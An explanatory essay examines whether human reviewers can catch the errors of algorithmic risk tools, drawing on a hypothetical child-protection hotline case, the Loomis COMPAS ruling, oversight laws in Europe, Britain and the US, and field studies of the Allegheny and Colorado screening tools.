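# Can human discretion guard against the harms of algorithmic decision support?

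## What is algorithmic decision support, and what is human discretion meant to do?

An algorithmic decision-support system is software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Judges use such systems to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial, child-protection workers to help decide which families to investigate, and welfare offices to help decide who qualifies for a benefit. Doctors and recruiters use them as well. The person keeps discretion, a term writers on public administration use for the authority to weigh the system's output against other considerations and to depart from it. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation, or from what its score implied, is called an override.

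Institutions often present this discretion as a protection, arguing that a person will catch the model's mistakes. Whether people do catch them depends a good deal on the kind of mistake and where in the process it arises.

Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes algorithmic decision support as a series of human choices about which decisions to support, which data to use, how to build the model and what to do with its output. The person who makes the final decision usually had no part in the earlier choices.

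### One call to a hotline

A primary-school teacher calls a county child-protection hotline about Sam, who is eight. He has come to school hungry all week in the same clothes, and he says he looks after his three-year-old sister in the evenings. The call worker must decide whether to "screen in" the call, which means opening an investigation of the family, or screen it out. US agencies take more than 4.1 million calls about abuse and neglect a year, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019). Sam's county is fictional, but its procedure is a simplified version of the one Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes for its hotline in Pennsylvania.

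The teacher's account may already contain an error. She may have misheard Sam, or may not know about an aunt who arrives at six. The worker can easily intervene at this stage because she is on the phone and can ask.

She then enters the names of everyone in the household, and the software collects their records of earlier calls, welfare claims, criminal cases, and mental-health treatment from county databases. Suppose it attaches another man's drug conviction to Sam's father because the two share a name. A worker can catch this by opening the file and comparing birth dates, but not by looking only at the finished score. Other faults in the data are harder to see because they lie in what earlier caseworkers entered on their forms. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena and Sage (2022) compared a risk-assessment form that more than 30 American states had adopted with the notes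 of caseworkers who used it. They found significant discrepancies between the scores on the form and what the caseworkers had written about the family's risk, which carry over into a model built on such forms.

The county's model estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The county uses removal as a stand-in for serious harm to children, which its databases do not record directly. Such stand-ins can be poor measures. Allegheny County dropped an early target, repeat calls to the hotline, because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews work that makes a broader objection, arguing that the targets of child-welfare models diverge from the goal of improving children's welfare and lead to punitive results for families. The call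 worker cannot fix a badly chosen target, so the developers or the officials who commissioned the model have to do it.

Next the software turns each probability into a whole number from 1 to 20, each covering a twentieth of past cases. Sam gets 15 and his sister 18. The county gives the whole call the highest score of any child in it, so the call scores 18. This score ranks the sister above about 85 percent of past cases, but it does not give the probability of her removal, which could be 20 percent in one county and 50 percent in another. A worker who reads 18 out of 20 as a 90 percent chance of removal misreads the score. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the tool's screen showed each child's score, with the highest emphasised, and also showed how often children at each score level entered foster care within two years.

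County officials have set a threshold at 18. The worker sees only a number if the score is below it. At 18 or above, the screen shows a "high risk" label with "investigate" already selected, and she needs her supervisor's approval to choose anything else. Where to set the threshold is a policy choice that a model can't determine. If officials raise it to 19, investigators will visit fewer safe families but also miss more children in danger. The supervisor can override the default for Sam's family, but only the officials can change the threshold.

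The worker now has the label, the files and the call. The teacher happened to mention that Sam's grandmother moved in on Sunday, which isn't recorded in any database. Facts that the decision-maker has and the model does not are called private information. The worker thinks the family needs food and childcare more than it needs an investigator, so she asks her supervisor to screen the call out. She may be right, or she may be placing too much faith in a grandmother she has never met.

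If the call goes forward, an investigator visits without having seen the score and forms a separate judgment, which gives the county another chance to discover a mistake. If the supervisor agrees to close it, nobody visits, and the county never learns what a visit would have found. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* points out that the decision to investigate can also change the likelihood of the outcome the model predicts. When the county next retrains its model, it will use data that its workers' decisions helped produce.

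### Scores, recommendations and automation

Below the threshold, the county's software provides only a score, and the worker decides how to respond. The default at 18 turns the score into an explicit recommendation, so researchers can count overrides as the cases in which the worker chose otherwise. When there is only a score, researchers must first decide what response it implied. A worker who closes a call scored 15 may have rejected the model's estimate, or may have taken 15 to mean a moderate risk that did not justify a visit.

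Under full automation, the software would open or close the case. Many laws treat this differently from a decision made by a person, but the two can be hard to tell apart. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process becomes in effect automated. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such human decisions. It also observes that before a person sees a recommendation, the software has already completed the intermediate steps behind it, such as selecting relevant data and drawing inferences from them.

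### Why leave the worker any discretion?

The argument for discretion is much older than these systems. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied public employees, such as teachers, police officers, judges and social workers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work. He called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their decisions, taken together, effectively become their agency's policy.

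These workers have to treat people alike, which requires rules fixed in advance. They also have to respond to each person's circumstances, which requires freedom to depart from the rules. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, uses Lipsky's term for this, the "essential paradox", and stresses that the two demands trade off against each other. Sam's family should get the same answer as any other family in the same situation, whichever worker picks up the phone, but a sensible answer may depend on the arrival of a grandmother, which no rule anticipated.

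Lipsky described a "built-in contradiction" in jobs that require workers to attend to the individual while the caseload forces them to process people in bulk. In his account, workers at best use their freedom to find shortcuts that are more or less fair, and at worst fall into favouritism and stereotyping. He still thought society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

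Decision support seems to combine a model's consistency with a person's attention to the individual. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, explain why attending to the individual falls to the person. A model applies criteria that its developers fixed beforehand or derived from past data. Developers can retrain it after a mistake, but it cannot reflect on a new feature of a case at the moment of decision. Human discretion therefore belongs where the formal procedure leaves uncertainty.

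Software also moves some discretion from front-line officials to the people who design the systems, an argument that Bovens and Zouridis made in 2002 and that *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) draws on. A call worker can make an exception to a practice for one family, but relaxing a rule in the software requires somebody to redesign it. The official who set the threshold at 18 in Sam's county probably affects more families in a year than any single call worker does.

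### Kinds of error

A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags, as when the county investigates Sam's mother and finds two safe, well-fed children. A false negative is a person the system wrongly fails to flag, as when another call scores 5, the worker closes it, and a month later the child is in hospital with injuries from a beating.

Such errors do not always mean that the model is defective. Suppose that courts later remove 30 of every 100 children with a score of 18. For the other 70, the flag was a false alarm, at least as measured by removal, even though the model estimated the risk correctly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes prognostic tasks like this one, where some uncertainty about the future will always remain, from diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the true answer now. The score based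 on a stranger's conviction in the father's file, by contrast, rests on an error that somebody could check today, and correcting the record would change the score.

If a clerk mixed up the two men by hand, the error is a one-off that affects one family. A systemic error has a single cause in the model, data or target and recurs in the same direction across many cases. For example, a faulty database query might return zero for every parent's past arrests and lower thousands of scores. A systemic error may cause aggregate harm, which is harm that can be shown only by comparing many decisions. If the model wrongly flags safe families in one ethnic group twice as often as in another, no single family's file will reveal the disparity.

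People who work with a machine's advice are also prone to errors that the machine did not make. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or to fail to act because it gave no warning, despite available evidence that it is wrong. Researchers divide it into two forms:

- A commission error is acting on a wrong output: the worker sends an investigator because of the "high risk" label, although the birth dates on her screen show that the conviction belongs to another man.
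- An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm: she closes a call scored 4, although the caller described a burn on the child's arm.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a system's advice even where it is more accurate than one's own judgment. For example, a worker might see one high score that isn't followed by the predicted outcome, and then ignore all later scores even though they predict better than she does. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that much of the research on automation bias comes from diagnostic work, such as in cockpits and hospitals, while research on aversion has mostly concerned forecasts. Neither tendency is a fixed human trait. Meyer cites experiments in which people preferred algorithmic judgments to human ones.

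### The claim and its five conditions

CNIL, the French data-protection authority, notes in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) that human oversight is "presented as an essential safeguard" for reliable and fair decisions. Green found that documents about contested American risk-assessment tools similarly treat discretion as a safety valve against mistaken or biased predictions. The claim is that a person with the authority to override a model will protect those affected from its errors.

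The claim that human discretion guards against the harms of algorithmic decision support has weaker and stronger versions. A weak version says only that a reviewer catches some mistakes that would otherwise go through. A stronger one says that having a reviewer makes it acceptable to use a model with known faults, which requires far more of the reviewer. Both versions concern a person judging single outputs as they arrive. They don't cover institutional oversight, which is control of whether and how an organisation uses the system at all.

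For discretion to work as a safeguard against a given error, five things have to be true.

1. The reviewer can notice the error. The call worker needs some sign that the 18 is suspect, such as a birth date that does not fit. An error buried in the model's weights may leave no sign on her screen.
2. She has information that the model lacks. Suspicion alone does not tell her what the right answer is. The grandmother's arrival might, and so might a birth date that the software held but failed to use.
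3. She departs from the model in the right cases. Suppose she reverses 20 recommendations, of which 8 were wrong and 12 were right. She has corrected 8 errors and created 12, and the county would have done better without her overrides.
4. She is free to depart. She needs formal authority, and also enough time to read the file and a supervisor who will not hold a reasonable disagreement against her.
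5. The harm is visible in the case at hand. A conviction in the wrong man's file meets this condition. An unequal rate of false positives between two groups does not, if all she ever sees is one family at a time.

EDPS adopts another list of conditions for effective oversight, from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. The first three overlap with the conditions above. The fourth adds motive, which matters because a worker rewarded for closing calls quickly may have little wish to look for errors. But a reviewer could satisfy all four conditions and still override the wrong cases, or never see a harm that shows up only in the county's statistics.

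All five conditions must hold for the same error, which is more demanding than it may sound. If, hypothetically, each condition held for 80 percent of the errors that had met the conditions before it, all five would hold for about 33 percent of errors (0.8⁵).

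## Why do courts, laws and agencies rely on human discretion?

The first argument for discretion is that fixed criteria leave out relevant facts, such as the arrival of Sam's grandmother. Officials cannot list in advance every fact that might matter. The county could add a box for resident grandparents to its database, but the next family may have a helpful neighbour, or a violent father who leaves for an oil rig on Monday. Many of these facts are also rare, so even if the county recorded them, it would have too few past cases to estimate how much weight each deserves.

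Some decisions also call for moral judgment. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), listed four commonly accepted purposes of a criminal sentence: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, which means keeping the offender away from the public. A forecast of reoffending is useful for segregation and perhaps for rehabilitation. But it doesn't measure how much punishment someone deserves for what he has already done, so a judge would have to decide that even if the forecast were flawless. Because this argument doesn't depend on any fault in the model, it gives the judge a reason to decide how much the forecast should count, but no reason to second-guess the forecast itself.

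Another reason for discretion is what officials owe the person they are judging. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), discusses this as individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits and not by generalising from earlier ones. A predictive model has to generalise from earlier cases. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes an example from the state's corrections department. A young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high on a scale for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence. The score may be accurate for such offenders as a group, but he could still reasonably ask for someone to consider his own case.

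Like algorithms, people generalise. A judge who thinks that young men with a certain kind of record always end up back in court is relying on experience that nobody else can inspect. But she can ask whether the generalisation fits the defendant, and the defendant can try to persuade her that it doesn't.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq examines several possible grounds for such a right, including people's interest in taking part in decisions about them and in hearing reasons. He finds none strong enough to support a general right to have a human decide. He instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning roughly that the state owes people a sound tool. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the official it replaces, a right to have the official decide could leave people with worse decisions.

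Binns and Huq disagree less than it may appear. Green cites both with approval, accepting that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable but holding that decisions involving ethical and contextual analysis need human judgment. That seems correct, and it is a good reason to leave a person in charge of decisions about Sam's family or a prison sentence. It is a much weaker reason to expect that person to make up for a faulty model, because the arguments about rare facts, moral purposes and individual consideration do not imply that a judge can tell when a score is too high. Courts and agencies have nevertheless also used discretion to make up for faulty models.

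### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the remaining charges but allowed the judge to consider them. The judge then ordered a presentence report, which included an assessment from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections departments place, manage and treat offenders.

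COMPAS combines information from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. It displays the risks of pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending as three bars, each on a scale from one to ten. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk on all three. The presentence report included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison, but the prosecutor still used them to argue the case. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record on supervision) and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years of confinement and five years of supervision after release.

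Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge could not know how COMPAS compared a defendant with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin, New York or California. The case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which had to address three complaints.

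The first concerned accuracy. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis could not check how COMPAS weighed the facts because Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret. The justices answered that he had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record. One answer listed 12 previous arrests, and he could challenge that number if it was wrong. This is a fair answer for errors in the data, such as the stranger's conviction in the file of Sam's father, but it doesn't help a defendant whose 12 arrests are correct and count for too much in the formula.

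Loomis also complained that a score built on group data had denied him an individualised sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that this would be a serious problem if the score had determined the sentence, but thought that as one consideration among several it gave the judge fuller information about Loomis. The court also pointed to overrides by staff at Wisconsin's corrections department, which predicts that they will disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the tool does not account for. The court expected judges to exercise the same kind of discretion.

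Loomis's last complaint was about gender. He said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender when choosing the sentence. He had not brought an equal-protection claim, which might have raised harder questions.

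So the court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score, within limits. A judge may use a score to help divert a low-risk offender from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and set conditions such as drug testing or electronic monitoring. The judge may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together, because a judge who decides that supervision in the community would be unsafe has usually also decided on prison.

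Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now include written cautions that the method is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. The report must also mention that some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. It isn't clear what a judge should do with that last caution. Judges have no figure for the size of any error, so one may discount a Black defendant's score slightly, another heavily, and a third not at all.

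The Wisconsin State Public Defender notes in *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) that the decision was unanimous, but two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack worried that her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider a score along with everything else, but relying on it would violate due process. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and had then refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

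### A score that changes nothing

The justices upheld Loomis's sentence largely because the sentencing judge said that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and they concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool, so there were clearly other grounds for it. But the judge gave his assurance about the sentence after Loomis had challenged it, and at the original hearing he had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. People cannot reliably report how much a number influenced them. Green makes the same point, citing experiments in which risk scores changed how people weighed a case without their realising it.

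Green's more basic objection is that the court's reasoning contradicts itself. Judges have no reason to look at a score if they may use it only to support outcomes they would have reached anyway. But the court hoped the score would improve sentencing, which it can do only by changing some sentences. The court should therefore have asked whether the tool was good enough to change them, instead of relying on judges' discretion.

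The best reply is that a factor can matter without being decisive in every case. A judge might sentence 100 people. In 90 of the cases, the crime and the defendant's record settle the question of probation whatever the score. In the other 10, the arguments are evenly balanced, and the judge leans towards probation if the score is low and against it if the score is high. Loomis could have been one of the 90. The judge could then truthfully say that the score did not affect Loomis's sentence, and still have good reason to consult scores in general. Lawyers treat other evidence this way. An employer's letter rarely keeps anyone out of prison by itself, but nobody concludes that judges should refuse to read such letters.

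This reply removes the contradiction, at least if the requirement of independent support means that the other factors must make a sentence defensible, not that they must make it the only possible one. Two different sets of probation conditions could both be defensible, and the score could help the judge choose between them. But the reply does not answer the other half of Green's objection. The score did change the outcome for the 10 people in the balanced cases. They are entitled to ask whether it was accurate, and in 2016 nobody had completed the Wisconsin study that would have told them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited evaluations from other states that reached different conclusions, and said it was in no position to judge the scientific reliability of the research. The judge in a close case is in no better position, yet the court relied on her to decide how much weight the score deserved.

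The Supreme Court of Indiana had taken a similar view six years earlier in *Malenchik v. State* (2010). It encouraged judges to use risk assessments. They could consider the results when deciding how an offender should serve a sentence, but could not treat them as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or use them to set the sentence's overall length. Green reports that the court left it to the "sound discernment and discretion of trial judges" to give the tools appropriate weight.

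### Forty-one policies

The two courts followed a common pattern. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that contain official rules or guidance on how people should oversee government algorithms. They were 23 passed or proposed laws, 8 pieces of policy guidance, and 10 manuals, policies and court decisions about American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by their central principle.

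| Central principle | Documents | Make-up of the group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All passed or proposed laws | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Emphasis on human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 pieces of guidance, 10 documents on American risk tools | *Loomis* and *Malenchik* |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 passed or proposed laws, 5 pieces of guidance | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

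Laws that limit solely automated decisions would not affect Sam's county much, since a person there already makes the final decision. Green observes that the same is true of most government systems that people protest. Where such a law does apply, an agency may be able to avoid it by adding an employee who approves whatever the software produces. Twelve of these laws let a person ask for human review after an automated decision. To benefit, a family that has lost its housing support has to know the right exists, request a review, and manage without the money until somebody answers.

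In documents that emphasise discretion, agencies and vendors use it to answer criticism of their tools. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services claimed that its screening tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Northpointe acknowledged that COMPAS makes mistakes and told its customers to encourage staff to override it. Arnold Ventures, which developed a pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment, stressed that judges did not have to follow it. Green argues that relying on discretion lets agencies and vendors promote a tool's strengths while deflecting criticism of it, citing Austria's public employment service. The service praised the precision of an algorithm that informed decisions about help for job seekers, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that a human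 had to review.

These numbers don't show how common each approach is among governments, because Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation, news stories and academic work, and deliberately sought out material on risk tools that were already controversial. An agency facing criticism has more reason than most to talk about its employees' discretion. But the survey shows that legislators, courts and vendors in many countries have relied on the idea. Green found that they rarely cited evidence for it, and that when they discussed research on how people work with algorithms, they usually expressed reservations.

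### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR, which many other countries have copied, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, permitted by law or based on the person's explicit consent, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

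For some years an organisation could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it because an employee signed off on every decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the figure to lenders. When a lender refused an applicant who then demanded information about the score, SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though a person at the lender makes the final choice. Otherwise, SCHUFA could deny having made the decision while the lender claimed not to know how the score worked.

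The European and Wisconsin judges both asked how much weight the score carried. The European judges had an account of how lenders generally behaved, which was that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Wisconsin justices had weaker evidence, because they relied on what one judge said about his own reasoning.

Inspectors and benefit offices often use software to choose the files that an official will examine. In its advice to the government, the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), concluded that an agency may do this without a specific statute if the selection has no consequences for anybody until a person has intervened meaningfully. The agency must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand, deal with it, and check again periodically. The authority repeated the conditions on discrimination to the Dutch tax administration in the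 *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, an explanation of its request for a plan. The authority evidently doesn't expect the official who reads the selected files to notice discrimination in how the software selected them.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, public benefits, policing and the courts. Under Article 14, the companies that build these systems must design them so that human overseers can understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, known as automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Green cites research in which the tendency persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Article 26 requires organisations that use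 the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Neither set of duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July and delayed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, a European who wants to challenge a model's role in a benefits decision has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

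Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act keeps the old restrictions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most others, it allows full automation if the organisation informs people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A person may therefore review these decisions only after somebody complains, when an error may already have done harm.

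Canada's federal government goes further for its own agencies. For decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in the 2021 version that Green quotes, requires specific points of human intervention and requires a human to make the final decision. Sam's county would already meet the second requirement.

In the United States, rules on human review vary by state and often by subject. Washington's 2020 law on facial recognition requires agencies to subject high-impact decisions to "meaningful human review". Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers must have a licensed physician or other qualified clinician, rather than an algorithm, decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's privacy agency has also adopted rules on automated decisions that businesses make about matters such as jobs and loans.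 Businesses already using such technology must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business with a properly involved reviewer falls outside them. Businesses therefore have a reason to appoint a reviewer, or at least to claim that they have one.

### When is human involvement meaningful?

Regulators have had to say what counts as meaningful human involvement. They generally say that a reviewer must have the authority, competence and information to change a result, and must actually consider doing so. In 2018 guidance that Green cites, European data-protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because someone has "rubberstamped" it. Both said that reviewers should weigh the recommendation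 alongside all other available information. Green objects that such documents rule out rubber-stamping without giving a standard for recognising anything better.

California's privacy rules are more specific. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to help organisations put meaningful human intervention into practice. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), quotes a comment that precedents from European and national courts are scarce.

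The authority published its final guidance that July. Reviewers must consider all relevant factors, not just those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). A call worker who only rereads the welfare and criminal records the software has already processed would fail this test. If she also weighs what the teacher told her about Sam's grandmother, she has at least done something the software couldn't. In its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority adds that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the reviewer's decision. Her workload is therefore relevant to whether her review counts, and since her employer controls it, she can't be solely responsible for making the review meaningful.

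The Dutch government also hopes that such review will help prevent unintentional exclusion or discrimination, which is one of the aims given in its notice about the guidance, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). But the tests mostly concern the reviewer's position and whether she thinks about the case. Of the five conditions for a safeguard, they cover her freedom to depart from the model and, to some extent, her access to information the model lacks.

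Some regulators look at how often reviewers disagree with the system. Green reports that European and British guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too routinely. A reviewer who has never changed anything may never have looked, but frequent disagreement does not show that a reviewer is making good decisions. Suppose a benefits system decides eligibility correctly in 95 of every 100 cases. A perfect reviewer would override it five times. One who overrides it 20 times looks more independent, but she has turned at least 15 correct decisions into wrong ones.

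## Can caseworkers catch a model's mistakes?

To test whether caseworkers override the right recommendations, researchers need cases where a model's output was wrong and someone later worked out the correct one. They seldom get such cases because agencies rarely admit to faults in their software. Allegheny County did, and the study that followed is probably the best field evidence that people can compensate for a faulty score.

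### The Allegheny glitch

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated predictive model to support decisions in child protection. Call workers could already look up a family's earlier reports, arrests and foster-care placements, but they had little guidance on how to interpret these records, and the county could not tell whether workers had read them. The tool condensed the records into a score.

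The tool originally combined two models. One predicted removal from home, and the other predicted repeat calls to the hotline, the target the county later dropped. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the household. As in Sam's county, a removal score of 18 or more also triggered a label, here "mandatory screen-in", which a worker could override only with a supervisor's approval.

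Some time after the launch, it emerged that the software's live database queries were returning zeros for some of the facts the models needed. A mother with four earlier reports to the hotline, for example, might have been scored as if she had none. Most of the scores workers saw were still right or nearly right, but a few were off by more than 12 points.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score on the worker's screen with a score recalculated afterwards from the records. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, such as those about bodily injury, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, a period that began before the tool was in use.

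Their test compares families whose scores looked the same on the screen. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. If workers had followed the screen blindly, the two shares would have been the same. Among families whose recalculated removal score was at least 18, workers investigated roughly the same share whatever the screen had shown, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

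The workers' decisions changed when the tool arrived, which suggests that they were not simply ignoring it. They still investigated about 45 percent of all calls, but among families with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Some evidence also suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. Of the families the county investigated in the band from 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score were accepted for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators who helped make these decisions had not seen the score, so they were not just following it.

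### Limits of the evidence

The workers compensated much less for scores that were too high. In most score bands, they investigated families with an overestimated score about as often as families with a correct one, and they held back more clearly only at the top of the scale. Overall, they investigated 66 percent of the calls that carried the "mandatory" label, and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. Some of the mislabeled families may still have needed a visit because of what the caller said.

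The recalculated score can also be wrong about a family. It is what the model would have produced with better inputs, so it keeps any fault in the model's weights or in the choice of what the model predicts. A worker whose decisions matched the score perfectly would have repeated those faults.

A subtler problem is that some of the records had changed by the time the scores were recalculated. For instance, the county might have identified a different person as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the zeros. But an investigation can produce new information, which could raise the recalculated scores of the families that workers chose to investigate and make the workers look more perceptive than they were.

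The comparison also doesn't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. Suppose a worker hears that a toddler is alone every night, opens the file, finds four earlier reports and sends an investigator. She has made up for a faulty score of 12, but she may never have asked whether it was right. This makes no difference to the toddler, but it matters for the wider claim about discretion, because her success depended on having the call and the correct records, and a reviewer who sees only the software's summary has neither.

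### Racial disparities

The glitch corrupted the inputs to the scores, but a model can treat one group worse than another even when its inputs are accurate. Another Allegheny study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), bears on whether workers compensate for this. Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the county would have made by following the score alone, and interviewed workers about how they used the score. They credited the workers with reducing the racial disparity.

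Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to run without people. For that reason, the comparison should not be treated as an evaluation of the county's policy. But measuring what the workers added requires a baseline, and the score alone is an obvious one. A more serious problem is that a smaller gap does not prove that workers corrected errors, since they could also narrow it by closing calls about Black children who needed help.

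Rittenhouse and colleagues instead examined how racial gaps changed after the tool was introduced. They studied nearly 80,000 calls from 2010 to 2019, mostly about neglect, in which workers could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a call involving a Black child than one involving only white children. With the tool, the gap shrank by about 3 points, and by a similar amount among families with the same risk score. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half.

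These estimates assume that investigation and removal rates for Black and white families would otherwise have moved in parallel. The past trends reported in the paper are consistent with that assumption but can't prove it. Two of the paper's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, lead a research programme on risk models of this kind, so they have a stake in the results.

The two studies are compatible, because one compares the combination of workers and algorithm with the algorithm alone, and the other compares it with the workers alone. Together, they suggest that the combination produced a smaller racial gap than either would have by itself. But Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the improvement was concentrated among high-risk calls, which the software marked for investigation by default. The gap therefore narrowed most where workers had the least freedom, which makes it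 harder to credit their discretion.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a field experiment with a similar tool. The figures here come from the February 2026 revision. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned each household to have its score available or not, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again.

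Teams of about five workers made the decisions at weekday-morning meetings. They heard the details of the call, looked at the score if the family had one, and talked until they agreed. The tool had no threshold or default, and using it was optional, but the teams' notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could. Its model relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the current call.

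Selective labels make an agency's own records a poor measure of whether its decisions helped, so Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state. Children whose households had a score available later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower, and that difference narrowly met the standard. An outage kept the teams from seeing the score for 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool. Those children fared about as well as the control group, which makes it a little more likely that the score itself caused the improvement.

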